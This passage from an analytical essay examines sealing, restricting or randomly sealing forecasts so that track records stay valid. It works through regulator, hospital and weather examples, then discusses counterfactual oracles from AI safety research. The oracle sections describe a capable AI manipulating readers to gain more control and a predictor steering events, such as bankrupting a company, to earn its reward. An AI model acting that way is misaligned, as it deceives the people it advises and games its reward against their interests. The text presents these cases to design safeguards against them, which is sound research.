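The observers can still protect the record by witnessing that each prediction came before the event. Shebalin lists 12 alarms between 2003 and 2007, four of them marked correct. One of the four was for an earthquake off Japan on 16 August 2005, but the researchers did not put the alarm on record until 1 October, which they disclosed and attributed to a delay in the data. If only alarms that the observers received before the earthquake counted, there would be three successes.

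Restricting the audience also doesn't settle what counts as a hit. The magnitude 7.9 Nepal earthquake of April 2015 struck within the accuracy limits of an M8 alarm for magnitude 8 or more, but outside the area of the test for magnitude 7.5. Kossobokov adds that a modified version of the algorithm would have predicted it, but nobody had entered that version in the test, so it can't be scored.

### How restrictions fail

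The more people see a forecast, the more likely it is to leak. If each of n people has an independent probability q of passing it on, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 1%, the chance of a leak is about 10% for ten people and 55% for the 80 in the room at the Early Warning Exercise. Brooks and colleagues report that fear of a leak is one reason for the exercise's secrecy, though they mention no actual leak. Rules against leaking also have limited reach. In 2017, Belgian media published exit polls that French law kept from voters.

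If a forecast leaks to the newspapers, the forecaster can mark the question as contaminated, but a leak to one investor may stay unknown, and readers will then trust a score they should not. How much a leak matters to the record depends on the question. In the 2006 example that Shebalin reproduces, the earthquake researchers e-mailed 47 people a shared password for current predictions. If one of them had passed it on, this might have caused panic, but it would not have changed the scores.

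Outsiders can also work out a forecast from what insiders do. Suppose a central bank's staff forecast high inflation in 30% of quarters, and the bank surprises markets with a rate rise in 80% of those quarters and in 20% of the others. After a surprise rise, the probability that the staff have forecast high inflation is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.

A trader who started at 30% has learned a lot without seeing the forecast. Similarly, if an AI laboratory's board reads a confidential forecast that a competitor will soon release a strong model, and the laboratory suddenly brings its own release forward, the competitor may guess why and speed up too. The board could prevent this by ignoring the forecast, but then it would gain nothing from seeing it.

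Published documents can also reveal a restricted forecast. Robinson describes a confidential IMF list of global risks, with a judgement of how likely each is. The IMF expects its country teams to take the global risks in their reports from this list, and it publishes many of those reports. A reader can therefore reconstruct the substance of the list by comparing the published reports.

Restriction also gives people with access an advantage over those without it. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that fewer than a third of member countries have direct access to the Early Warning Exercise. A minister may attend on behalf of several countries, and Robinson found that those who attend do not always brief the other countries they represent. A country without direct access may therefore have less time to prepare for a shock, even if it is more exposed than the countries that have it.

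Unequal access can also distort comparisons between forecasters. An adviser who has seen the staff's forecast can copy it and appear as skilled as the staff, while an outsider has to forecast without it. To let readers allow for this, a forecaster can publish, with each score, a list of who saw the forecast and when. Readers would then at least know that the minister in the earlier example knew about the 60% forecast before deciding how hard to push the bill, though the list cannot measure contamination.

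## What does a decision-maker lose when a forecast is sealed?

A restricted forecast can still guide the few people who see it, but a sealed forecast guides nobody until the question resolves, when it is too late to act. The loss is the forecast's decision value, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with the forecast than without it. The standard formula is

V = E_f[max_a E(U | a, f)] − max_a E(U | a).

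Here a is an action, f is the forecast, U measures how good the result is, and E means an average weighted by probability. With the forecast, the decision-maker can choose the best action for whichever forecast arrives, so their expected result is the average over all the forecasts that might arrive. The formula takes this average and subtracts the best result they can expect without the forecast.

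For one decision-maker who understands the forecast, V is never below zero, because they can always ignore it. V is zero if no forecast would change their decision. The formula leaves out other readers, whose reactions may do harm. For example, hiding a forecast may be better if publishing it would start a bank run.

### A regulator with an accurate adviser

Suppose a regulator decides, for each new AI model, whether to order extra safeguards before release. A serious incident in the model's first year would cost $10 million, and safeguards costing $4 million would prevent it. An adviser accurately puts the risk at 70% for a third of the models and 10% for the rest, an average of 30%.

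Without the forecasts, the regulator expects to lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 per model by doing nothing. Safeguards would cost 4, so it does nothing. With the forecasts, it orders safeguards for the 70% models, where it would otherwise expect to lose 7, and accepts an expected loss of 1 on each of the others. The average cost is

1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2.

The forecasts therefore save 3 − 2 = 1 per model, and the decision-maker loses that saving if they are sealed. Perfect forecasts would have cut the cost to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the adviser saves 1 out of a possible 1.8.

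A sealed forecast has no value for the decision it concerns, but its score can help the regulator decide how far to trust later advice. Suppose the regulator thinks the adviser's warnings might be random, in which case the risk after a warning would be only 30%. If it thinks the adviser has less than a 25% chance of being accurate, it should ignore the warnings, because it would put the risk after a warning below 40%, too low to justify safeguards. A good record on sealed forecasts could raise that chance enough for the regulator to act on later warnings.

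### Useful advice can look like bad forecasting

While the forecasts stay sealed, the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.21 on the 70% models and 0.09 on the others, or 0.13 on average. Someone who always forecasts 30% would have an expected score of 0.21, so the record correctly ranks the adviser higher.

If the adviser releases the forecasts, the regulator prevents every incident that had a 70% forecast. Each of those forecasts then scores 0.7² = 0.49, and the adviser's average score worsens to 0.223, while the average score of the person who always says 30% improves to 0.117.

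| | Regulator's expected cost per model | Accurate adviser's score | Score for always saying 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts sealed | 3 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Forecasts released | 2 | 0.223 | 0.117 |

Someone who always said 10% would look even better, at 0.063. If the regulator replaced its adviser with that person, it would stop ordering safeguards, the incidents would return, and its cost would go back up to 3.

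Even imperfect safeguards can make the adviser look worse than the person who always says 30%, as long as they prevent more than about 43% of incidents. For the 70% models, safeguards are worth buying only if they prevent more than 57% of incidents, so in this example any safeguards worth buying will make the better forecaster look worse.

Hospitals face the same problem with models that predict harm to patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) warned that a model's measured performance can decline once people act on its predictions, particularly if they act successfully. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published hospital model. They assumed that doctors treated more of the patients the model flagged and that the treatment sometimes worked. As treatment became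 more common and more effective, measured accuracy fell significantly, although the model was as good as before. They warn that hospitals might therefore abandon effective models.

A test of calibration can mislead in the same way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified case that any model well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions. The adviser's 70% forecasts are calibrated while sealed, but once they are released, none of the predicted incidents happen. A regulator that required calibration after release would reject this adviser and keep one whose advice made no difference.

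A forecast's good record after release can be a sign of harm. In an invented example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the cancer patients whom a model expects to die soonest, although their fast-growing tumours respond better to it than slower-growing ones do. These patients then die even sooner, and the model appears to distinguish them from other patients as well as before, or better.

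Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the record instead of hiding forecasts, by estimating how many events the warnings prevented and adding them back. In the regulator's example, about 30 of 100 models would have had incidents without the advice and about 7 do with it, so the advice prevented about 23. The adviser had warned about 33 models, and 23 out of 33 is 70%, as forecast. The correction depends on a sound estimate of the intervention's effect. A hospital may be able to get one by comparing many treated and untreated patients, but an AI regulator will rarely have enough similar cases, unless it hides some forecasts at random.

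### When the loss is large

A decision-maker loses nothing from sealing if the forecast would not have changed the decision. To minimize expected cost, a decision-maker should act only if the event's probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces this cost-loss model back to 1952. The regulator's threshold is 4/10 = 40%, which lies between the adviser's two forecasts. The next table shows what happens if the safeguards cost more or less.

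| Cost of safeguards | Without the forecasts, the regulator protects | With them, it protects | Loss from sealing, per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All models | All models | 0 |
| 2 | All models | Only the 70% models | 0.67 |
| 3 | All or none (equal cost) | Only the 70% models | 1.33 |
| 4 | None | Only the 70% models | 1 |
| 6 | None | Only the 70% models | 0.33 |
| 8 | None | None | 0 |

The loss is greatest at a cost of 3, where the regulator, without advice, has no reason to prefer either choice. A public forecast may also help many people with different thresholds, and they all lose something when it is sealed.

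A sealed track record gives only a rough idea of this loss. According to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), if users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a forecast's overall value to them matches its Brier skill score, which compares its Brier score with that of always giving the average rate. In the example, the adviser's sealed Brier score is 0.08 better than that of always saying 30%. Such a group of users would save an average of 0.4 per model, although the table shows that individual users may save nothing or more than three times that average.

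The Brier score is especially misleading for rare disasters. *GenCast* points out that it gives much weight to probability thresholds that hardly matter in practice, since preparing for an extreme event is often worthwhile even when its probability is small. Suppose an incident would cost 1,000 and safeguards that prevent it cost 20, so the safeguards are worth buying when the risk is above 2%. An adviser who correctly raises the estimated risk from 1% to 5% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0016, but saves the regulator 50 − 20 = 30 on average.

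Higher stakes increase the decision-maker's loss from sealing but don't change the forecast's score. If the incident and the safeguards both cost a thousand times as much, the loss is a thousand times as large.

The loss also depends on whether people can correct a mistake later. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so a late warning may still prevent most of the harm. Once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall every copy, so a later warning is far less useful. If the regulator can hold up a release until the forecast opens, the delay is its only loss. Holding up the release doesn't help with a forecast sealed until resolution, because the question will not resolve until the model has been in use.

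### What timely weather forecasts are worth

Advice to the regulator damages the adviser's record because the safeguards prevent the forecast event. If the regulator instead spent the 4 on emergency preparations that prevented all the damage but not the incident, it would save just as much, and the adviser's expected score would stay at 0.13. Weather forecasts also reduce damage without changing the event, so they are useful for measuring what timely forecasts are worth.

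*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) studied the 31 hurricanes that reached land in the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. Counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for emergency protection than counties with a forecast of weaker winds. Where the forecast wind speed was 10 metres per second too low, damage was $220 million higher per county than with a perfect forecast, after accounting for actual wind and rain.

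Hurricane forecasts began to improve much faster after the government started a programme in 2007 to improve them. Molina and Rudik estimate that this has reduced the total cost of hurricanes, including the cost of protection, by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The benefit came entirely from counties that had hurricane-force winds.

These figures measure the value of accuracy, not what a decision-maker would lose from a day's delay. Molina and Rudik averaged forecasts made one, two and three days before landfall and left the effect of timing to later research. They note, however, that installing temporary levees requires more notice than sending generators to hospitals.

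Anand (2023), in *The Value of Forecast Improvements*, measured how the timing of winter weather advisories affects vehicle crashes, using police records from 734 counties in 11 US states from 2008 to 2018. Advisories issued earlier tend to be for worse storms, which cause more crashes. Anand therefore compared days in the same county and the same month of the same year, and controlled for both the forecast and the actual weather.

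Each extra hour of notice reduced crashes on the day of the advisory by about 0.5%. Over a year, the notice that advisories already gave prevented about 10 crashes per 100,000 people and saved about $150 million in the 11 states. With more notice, people visited fewer places, according to phone location data, and snowplough crews in Iowa did more work on the roads. Anand's estimate implies that a weather service that held back every advisory for 12 hours would lose a crash reduction of about 6% on those days.

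More notice usually means less accuracy. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that the economic value of most forecasts it tested fell as the notice period grew. But its calculation leaves out the benefit of extra time to prepare, which mattered more than accuracy on the roads. A fairly short notice period (the 25th percentile) reduced crashes by about 8% and a fairly long one (the 75th) by about 16%, while typical errors in the snow forecast changed the number of crashes by less than 5%. The published version of the study, *Does Getting Forecasts Earlier Matter?* (Anand, 2025), adds that the benefit of each further hour does not shrink as notice grows.

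This may not hold for other hazards. Anand cites a 2008 study by Simmons and Sutter suggesting that getting a tornado warning earlier does not reduce injuries or deaths. How much notice a decision-maker needs depends on how long the useful responses take. A driver can cancel a trip in a minute, but a regulator may need a year to write a rule. In that case, a forecast that opens six months before the event would come too late.

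### Releasing the forecast late

A forecaster can compromise by keeping a forecast sealed for part of the period it covers. In the regulator's example, suppose that incidents are equally likely in each month of the year, and that safeguards still cost 4 no matter when the regulator orders them but prevent only the incidents that would come afterwards.

| Release of the forecasts | Decision value per model | Accurate adviser's score | Score for always saying 30% |
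|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1.00 | 0.223 | 0.117 |
| After 3 months | 0.65 | 0.200 | 0.140 |
| After 6 months | 0.30 | 0.177 | 0.163 |
| After 9 months | 0 | 0.130 | 0.210 |

After six months, half of the eventual incidents have already happened. If a model started with a 70% chance of an incident and hasn't had one yet, its chance is now 54%, so the regulator still orders safeguards. After nine months, the chance is 37%, which is below the regulator's threshold, so the regulator no longer orders safeguards and the forecast is worthless. A six-month delay loses 70% of the forecasts' value and still leaves the better forecaster with the worse score. Only a delay of about 7 to 8.5 months puts the adviser ahead while the forecasts still have some value, and that value is less than 0.2.

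The adviser can get a cleaner record by splitting each question at the release date. If the forecasts are released after six months, the adviser would also give the probability of an incident in those first six months, which is 35% for the riskier models and 5% for the others. Nobody can react to these forecasts before they resolve, so reactions can't affect their score. The adviser would expect a score of 0.1075, against 0.1275 for someone who always gave the average of 15%. That lead of 0.02 is much smaller than the 0.08 over a full sealed year, so it would take many more questions to distinguish skill from luck. The score also wouldn't measure the adviser's skill at forecasting further ahead.

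### Releasing only a warning level

A forecaster can also publish a warning level and seal the exact probability. Suppose the adviser labels a model red if its risk is above 40% and green otherwise. The regulator makes the same choices as it would with the exact probabilities and still saves 1 per model. But it also prevents the same incidents, so the exact probabilities still score 0.223 when the adviser unseals them. A warning level protects the record only if it makes some readers less likely to prevent the event, and those readers lose the benefit of the forecast.

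The level also loses value if the boundary is in the wrong place. Suppose red starts at 50% and a model has a 45% risk. The regulator sees green, assumes the risk is about 10%, as it is for most green models, and does nothing. At the true risk, its expected loss is 4.5, while safeguards would have cost 4. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) scores warnings by regret, the extra cost compared with acting on a perfect forecast. This regulator's regret is 6 for an incident it failed to prevent (10 minus the 4 it would have spent on safeguards) and 4 for unnecessary safeguards. No single boundary minimizes regret for all readers if their costs differ.

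Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when their probabilities are rounded to coarse levels. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made about international politics between 2011 and 2015, and replaced each probability with the midpoint of its level. With three equal levels, anything above 67% became 83%. The superforecasters in the next table were the top 2% of performers each year.

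| Number of equal levels | Average worsening of the Brier score, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | 12% | 236% |
| 7 | 2% | 40% |

The best forecasters lost most because they had the lowest scores to begin with and could give well-founded probabilities close to 0% or 100%. When forecasts are rounded to two levels, 98% becomes 75%, and if the event happens, the forecast's score rises from 0.0004 to 0.0625. A few extreme cases raised the superforecasters' average losses, but even their median loss with two levels was 142%. The forecasts were made only 76 days ahead on average, so the loss may be different for questions about AI that take years to resolve.

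Decision-makers can lose more when a level is described only in words, because they may misunderstand it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Friedman and colleagues recount that the written report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success", which Kennedy took to mean the odds were favourable. A forecaster who publishes only a level should therefore state the range of probabilities it covers.

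## Can some forecasts be sealed at random while the rest are used?

Sealing every forecast protects the track record from the forecasts' own influence but leaves decision-makers without advice. Random sealing is a compromise in which a lottery selects some forecasts to stay hidden until they resolve. Only those count towards the track record, and decision-makers use the rest.

The idea comes from research on AI safety. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) studied oracles, which are AI systems that can affect the world only by answering questions. They feared that a very capable oracle would manipulate its readers, for example into giving it more control. To prevent this, they proposed the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

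### The procedure

A regulator could use the same design with any adviser, human or AI.

1. The regulator writes down the question, the resolution rule and the chance of sealing, say one in five.
2. The adviser makes a forecast and publishes a commitment to it.
3. A random draw decides whether the forecast stays hidden.
4. If it does, nobody reads it before resolution, and the regulator decides as it would have done without an adviser.
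5. If it doesn't, the regulator reads the forecast and acts on it, and the forecast never counts towards the record.
6. When a question with a hidden forecast resolves, the adviser opens the forecast, and its score goes into the record, good or bad.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, an automated system stores the hidden answer, measures the outcome and pays the reward. If people are going to read the answer, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before they see it. The reward is therefore

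reward = I × S(outcome, answer),

where I is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule, here one where higher is better. The oracle does best by giving the outcome it expects if nobody reads the answer. A hidden answer cannot change that outcome, so the oracle has a fixed target.

The draw must come after the forecast. An adviser who knew which forecasts would count could work hard on those and neglect the rest, and a good record would then be weak evidence about the advice the regulator actually receives. Paul Christiano makes this point about training AI systems in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where he proposes choosing training examples at random after the system has responded to them. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* quotes his reasoning that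 if the system can't predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases that count and those that don't.

Outsiders should be able to check the draw too. Otherwise, the adviser's friends could repeat it until they liked the result. The public random numbers from drand, the network behind tlock, would work. For example, the regulator could announce that a forecast stays hidden if the first drand number after the commitment is divisible by five.

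The draw must also be independent of the forecast's content. The regulator's adviser from the earlier example puts the risk of a serious incident at 70% for a third of new AI models and at 10% for the rest. If a nervous official seals only 10% of the 70% forecasts and 25% of the others, a fifth of all forecasts are still hidden, but only a sixth of those are 70% forecasts. On the hidden forecasts, the adviser's average lead over someone who always says 30% shrinks from 0.08 to 0.06. The sealing also leaks information, because a regulator who knows the official's habits can work out that models with a hidden forecast have an average risk of 20%, not 30%.

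### No reward for steering events

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) describe an AI system that predicts that a share will be worth nothing within a week. If enough people trust the system, the prediction may bankrupt the company, and the system then earns its full reward for being correct. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by causing a bankruptcy this way, because it is rewarded only for predictions that nobody reads, and an unread prediction can't affect the company.

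The same holds for the drift model, in which a forecaster could gain by publishing 0% for an event with a 30% probability. If only hidden forecasts are scored, forecasting 0% instead of 30% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30, so the forecaster does best by reporting 30%.

This removes the reward for steering, but an adviser may have other motives. A human adviser with shares in an AI laboratory might still slant a forecast to help the laboratory. If one forecast in five is sealed, the expected penalty for doing so is only a fifth of what it would be if every forecast were sealed. An AI system may also learn a different aim from the one its training rewards, as the forum post on counterfactual oracles points out.

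Sealing forecasts at random takes more work than asking an AI system to forecast as if nobody would read the answer, but it makes that premise true for a known share of questions and produces the scores a track record needs. As an example of the imagined version, Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, designed an oracle that plans for a world where its users always see a blank screen. Such a system has to predict a situation that never occurs in its records. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that if the premise contradicts what the system knows, any probability could seem valid.

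### How many forecasts must stay hidden?

For each sealed question, the adviser's lead is the Brier score of always saying 30% minus the adviser's own score.

| Adviser's forecast | Outcome | Share of sealed questions | Adviser's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Incident | 23.3% | +0.40 |
| 70% | No incident | 10.0% | −0.40 |
| 10% | Incident | 6.7% | −0.32 |
| 10% | No incident | 60.0% | +0.08 |

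The average lead is 0.08, but results on single questions vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.24. After n sealed questions, the standard error of the average is 0.24/√n. With 36 questions it is 0.04, so the expected lead is two standard errors, the usual threshold for treating a difference as more than luck.

Even then, the adviser has only about an even chance of passing the test, because the observed lead will fall below its expected value about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 71 sealed questions. Distinguishing two good advisers takes many more. If one leads the other by only 0.02 and the standard deviation is the same, the expected lead reaches two standard errors only after 576 questions.

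Each sealed forecast costs the regulator an average of $1 million in lost decision value, so sealing 36 costs about $36 million. Sealing a smaller share of the forecasts doesn't change the cost per score, but the regulator gets useful advice from the unsealed ones in the meantime.

| Share of forecasts sealed | Questions needed for 36 scores | Value lost | Value of the released forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
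| All | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| One in two | 72 | 36 | 36 |
| One in five | 180 | 36 | 144 |
| One in twenty | 720 | 36 | 684 |

The slower test is wasteful if the adviser's warnings are no better than random. A regulator that follows such warnings pays 4 for safeguards against an expected loss of only 3 for each flagged model. With a third of the models flagged, it would waste about 48 on the 144 released forecasts. Sealing the first 36 forecasts would have exposed the adviser sooner. But an adviser who knows that the test is over can stop trying, and an AI adviser may change with every update. The regulator could therefore seal a large share at first and a smaller one later, as long as it never stops completely.

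Hospitals face a similar choice when they update a model that predicts illness. If doctors treat the patients it flags, new data make those patients look safer than they would be untreated. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose withholding the model's scores from a random group of patients and using only that group to train the next version. If n of N patients go without scores, the total cost is

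k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n patients. With a larger group, more patients miss the benefit of a score now, but the next model is better.

They applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated the best group size at about 10,300 with one method and about 13,300 with another, roughly 3% of patients. These figures rest partly on synthetic data. An AI regulator with 180 forecasts would have to seal a much larger share, because 3% would be only five forecasts.

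Random sealing also allows the comparison that the Financial Bubble Experiment could not make, between events whose forecasts people saw and events whose forecasts they didn't. In the regulator's example, about 30% of models with sealed forecasts have an incident, against about 7% of the others. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, studied how to detect a prediction's influence by assigning predictions at random. Their formula for the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

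N = 3.84 × [2(p₁ + p₂) − (p₁ + p₂)²] / [2(p₁ − p₂)²],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' incident rates. For 30% and 7% it gives about 22 cases per group. If the advice reduced the rate only from 30% to 28%, it would take about 4,000. Random sealing can therefore reveal a strong influence within a few years, but a regulator of AI models will never have enough cases to detect a slight one.

### Sealing low-stakes questions more often

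The regulator can lower the cost by sealing more of the forecasts that matter least. Suppose 90 of the 180 models are small and 90 are large. Sealing a forecast costs 0.2 for a small model and 1.8 for a large one, because both incidents and safeguards cost nine times as much for large models. The average cost of sealing a forecast is still 1.

| Sealing rule | Small models sealed | Large models sealed | Standard error of the lead | Value lost |
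|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for all | 18 of 90 | 18 of 90 | 0.04 | 36 |
| More small models | 36 of 90 | 12 of 90 | 0.04 | 28.8 |

The second rule seals 12 more forecasts but loses 20% less. The loss is lowest when the chance of sealing a forecast is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss from sealing it. Sealing a large-model forecast here loses nine times as much, so it should be a third as likely to be sealed.

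The regulator must then reweight the scores, or small models will count too heavily in the record. Each sealed small model represents 90/36 = 2.5 models, and each sealed large one represents 7.5. Suppose the adviser's lead is 0.10 on small models but only 0.02 on large ones, so the true average is 0.06. A simple average of the 48 scores would give 0.08. Multiplying each score by its weight and dividing the total by 180 gives 0.06.

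This works only if the regulator fixes and publishes each forecast's chance of being sealed before the draw, and none of those chances is zero. If the regulator never seals forecasts about the largest models, no weighting can show how good the adviser is at judging them. If some chances are very small, a single lucky forecast with a weight of 100 could decide the whole record.

### When the hidden answer gets out another way

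A released forecast can affect the outcome of a sealed question. If two models come from the same laboratory and the regulator reads a 70% forecast for one, it may order safeguards for both. The regulator may also learn from released forecasts which features worry the adviser, then use them to guess the sealed forecasts. If it correctly guesses a fifth of the sealed warnings and orders safeguards for those models, the adviser's lead falls from 0.08 to about 0.04.

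Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues expect the same problem in hospitals, where doctors may learn how a score behaves and use that knowledge to treat patients without scores. They suggest that some doctors could treat only patients with scores and others only patients without. A regulator could also divide its staff into two teams, or choose at random which laboratories, rather than which models, have their forecasts sealed. Grouping makes the test slower, however, because forecasts about the same laboratory tend to be right or wrong together. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.25 between forecast scores in the same group, the regulator needs twice as many sealed forecasts (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2), or 72 instead of 36.

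A second adviser can do more damage. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if the draw hides one oracle's answer, nobody should put the same question to another. Suppose two equally accurate advisers each have one in five forecasts sealed, in separate draws. For 80% of the first adviser's sealed forecasts, the regulator can read the second adviser's forecast, act on it and prevent the incident. The first adviser then scores about 0.07 worse on average than someone who always says 30%, even though nobody read the forecasts being scored. Both forecasts are sealed on only 4% of questions, so getting 36 scores that neither forecast could have influenced takes 900 questions. If a single draw covers both advisers, 180 questions are enough.

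A comment on the forum post about counterfactual oracles describes how this could happen in financial markets. Several groups might each build an oracle and hide its answers at random without coordinating. Each oracle would then learn from events that the others had influenced.

Even a single draw may not be enough if AI systems can predict one another. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that another system might work out what the hidden answer would have been and tell people, and it identifies no clean way to prevent this. For a regulator, the risk grows as more forecasters use the same AI models, since a rival with the same model and data could reproduce a sealed forecast by asking the same question.

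### The ethical cost

The 36 units of lost value include harm from serious incidents that the regulator would otherwise have prevented. About 12 of the 36 sealed forecasts would be 70% warnings, and about eight of the models they covered would go on to have such incidents. If people could die in these incidents, few regulators would accept them for the sake of a better track record.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding scores for a small group of patients can do less harm than withholding none, because the harm is confined to that group, whereas a model that the hospital can't update properly eventually misleads doctors about everyone. They accept that the method is unsuitable where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable, and find it easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay. Their argument is weaker for an AI regulator that can test its adviser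 on less dangerous questions, though the regulator then has to assume that the adviser's skill on those questions carries over to more dangerous ones.

An emergency exception for alarming forecasts defeats the purpose of sealing at random. Suppose every forecast is either 10% or 70%, and an official reads the sealed ones and releases those at 70%. The regulator can then infer that any forecast still sealed is 10%. Sealing those does no harm, because the regulator wouldn't have ordered safeguards for those models anyway, but the sealed forecasts can no longer be used to test the 70% warnings, which were the only forecasts that changed its decisions. An exception based on the question, such as never sealing forecasts about models that could help make biological weapons, leaves a gap in the record but doesn't bias the rest.

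### Does a sealed forecast describe the wrong world?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle answers the wrong question. It forecasts what will happen if nobody reads the answer, but anyone reading it knows this premise is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast describes a different situation from the one they are in.

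In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely a start-up is to succeed, knowing that investors will also read the answer. The chance is 40% if no forecast is published. In Heitzig's model, publishing 40% discourages people enough to lower the chance to about 31%, and publishing 31% lowers it to about 23%. Repeating this correction eventually leads to 10%, which is still accurate once published. A forecast of 40% would score well on sealed questions even though it would be too high whenever somebody used it.

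Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only the cases in which its prediction stayed hidden. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

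An alternative is to publish a fixed point, a forecast that comes true once people have read it. For that company it is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But the founder's forecast, like the bank's in the first section, has three fixed points (10%, 80% and 90%), and an oracle that chose among them would be deciding the start-up's future. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving this choice to separate software that follows explicit criteria people can audit, including a preference for the safer forecast.

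Heitzig wants to remove the choice altogether by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability that the oracle expects if it publishes the set C. The answer is the smallest set for which

C = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C, including the empty set}.

The oracle's answer is a set of probabilities. However readers narrow the set down, the resulting probability is in it, and every probability in the set results from some way of narrowing it down. To build the set, the oracle starts with the probability that would result if it refused to answer. It adds the probability that would result from publishing that figure, then those that would result from publishing any part of the set so far. It continues until nothing new appears, or in some cases adds the limit that the figures approach.

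If the oracle may report only ranges, its answer often runs from the outcome without a forecast to the self-fulfilling one that repeated correction would reach. This holds when higher forecasts never lower the outcome, small changes in the forecast don't cause jumps in the outcome, and a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the figures within it. The range is 6 to 10.5 for the company and 10% to 40% for the founder. The founder's range leaves out 80% and 90%, although both would come true if published. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling figure gives 10% to 90%, and Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

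These ranges account for the forecast's influence, but they make a poor track record. The Brier score requires a single probability, and a forecaster who says 10% to 90% can hardly be wrong. Heitzig would instead score the internal estimates of f, which are single probabilities. But only the estimate for the published answer can be checked against an outcome, and Heitzig acknowledges that estimating the others is an open problem.

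For warnings, the counterfactual reading is often more useful. Holtman argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that they can prove wrong by acting on them. The regulator orders safeguards if the forecast risk is above 40%. For a model with a 70% risk, any forecast above 40% leads to no incidents and any forecast below 40% leaves the risk at 70%, so no published figure comes true. Bengio and colleagues' software can then choose the forecast that misses by the least, which here is just under 40%. The regulator would do nothing, and the risk would stay at 70%. Their design includes a guardrail that withholds answers likely to cause serious harm, which might catch this case, but the aim of self-consistency still favours the forecast that leaves the risk in place.

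Heitzig's method does better here, giving {0%, 70%} for the risky models and {10%} for the others. The regulator can tell the two groups apart, but it has to work out for itself that 0% is the risk with safeguards and 70% is the risk without them, which is the counterfactual forecast it needs.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a medical example of a self-consistent forecast that misleads. A patient has a 50% risk of illness without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the forecast is higher. A forecast of 30% may come true because it leads doctors to give moderate treatment, which lowers the risk to 30%. The forecast would look accurate, but the patient would get weaker treatment than the untreated risk of 50% calls for.

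The counterfactual reading works in these cases because the regulator and the doctors do nothing unless a forecast persuades them to act. Heitzig's objection is entirely right if safeguards cost only 2, so that the regulator orders them for every model when it has no advice. If nobody reads the forecasts, there are then no incidents, and an accurate adviser must forecast 0% for every model. A regulator that took this to mean the models were safe would drop the safeguards, and a third of the models would then have a 70% risk.

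Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody gives the treatment when the answer is hidden. The regulator could likewise promise to order no safeguards for models with sealed forecasts, so that the adviser would again forecast the risk without them. But this would raise the loss from each sealed forecast from 0.67 to 1.67. The regulator could avoid this increase by asking for two forecasts, one assuming safeguards and one assuming none.

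## When is an open conditional forecast better than a sealed one?

The main alternative to secrecy is a conditional forecast, in which the adviser publishes the probability of an incident under each action the regulator might take. The regulator reads the forecast before acting, and only the probability for the action it takes counts towards the adviser's record. For a risky model, the adviser might publish a 70% chance of an incident without safeguards and a 0% chance with them. If the regulator orders safeguards and there is no incident, the 0% forecast scores a perfect 0, whereas a plain forecast of 70% would have scored 0.49.

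### How conditioning removes the forecast's influence

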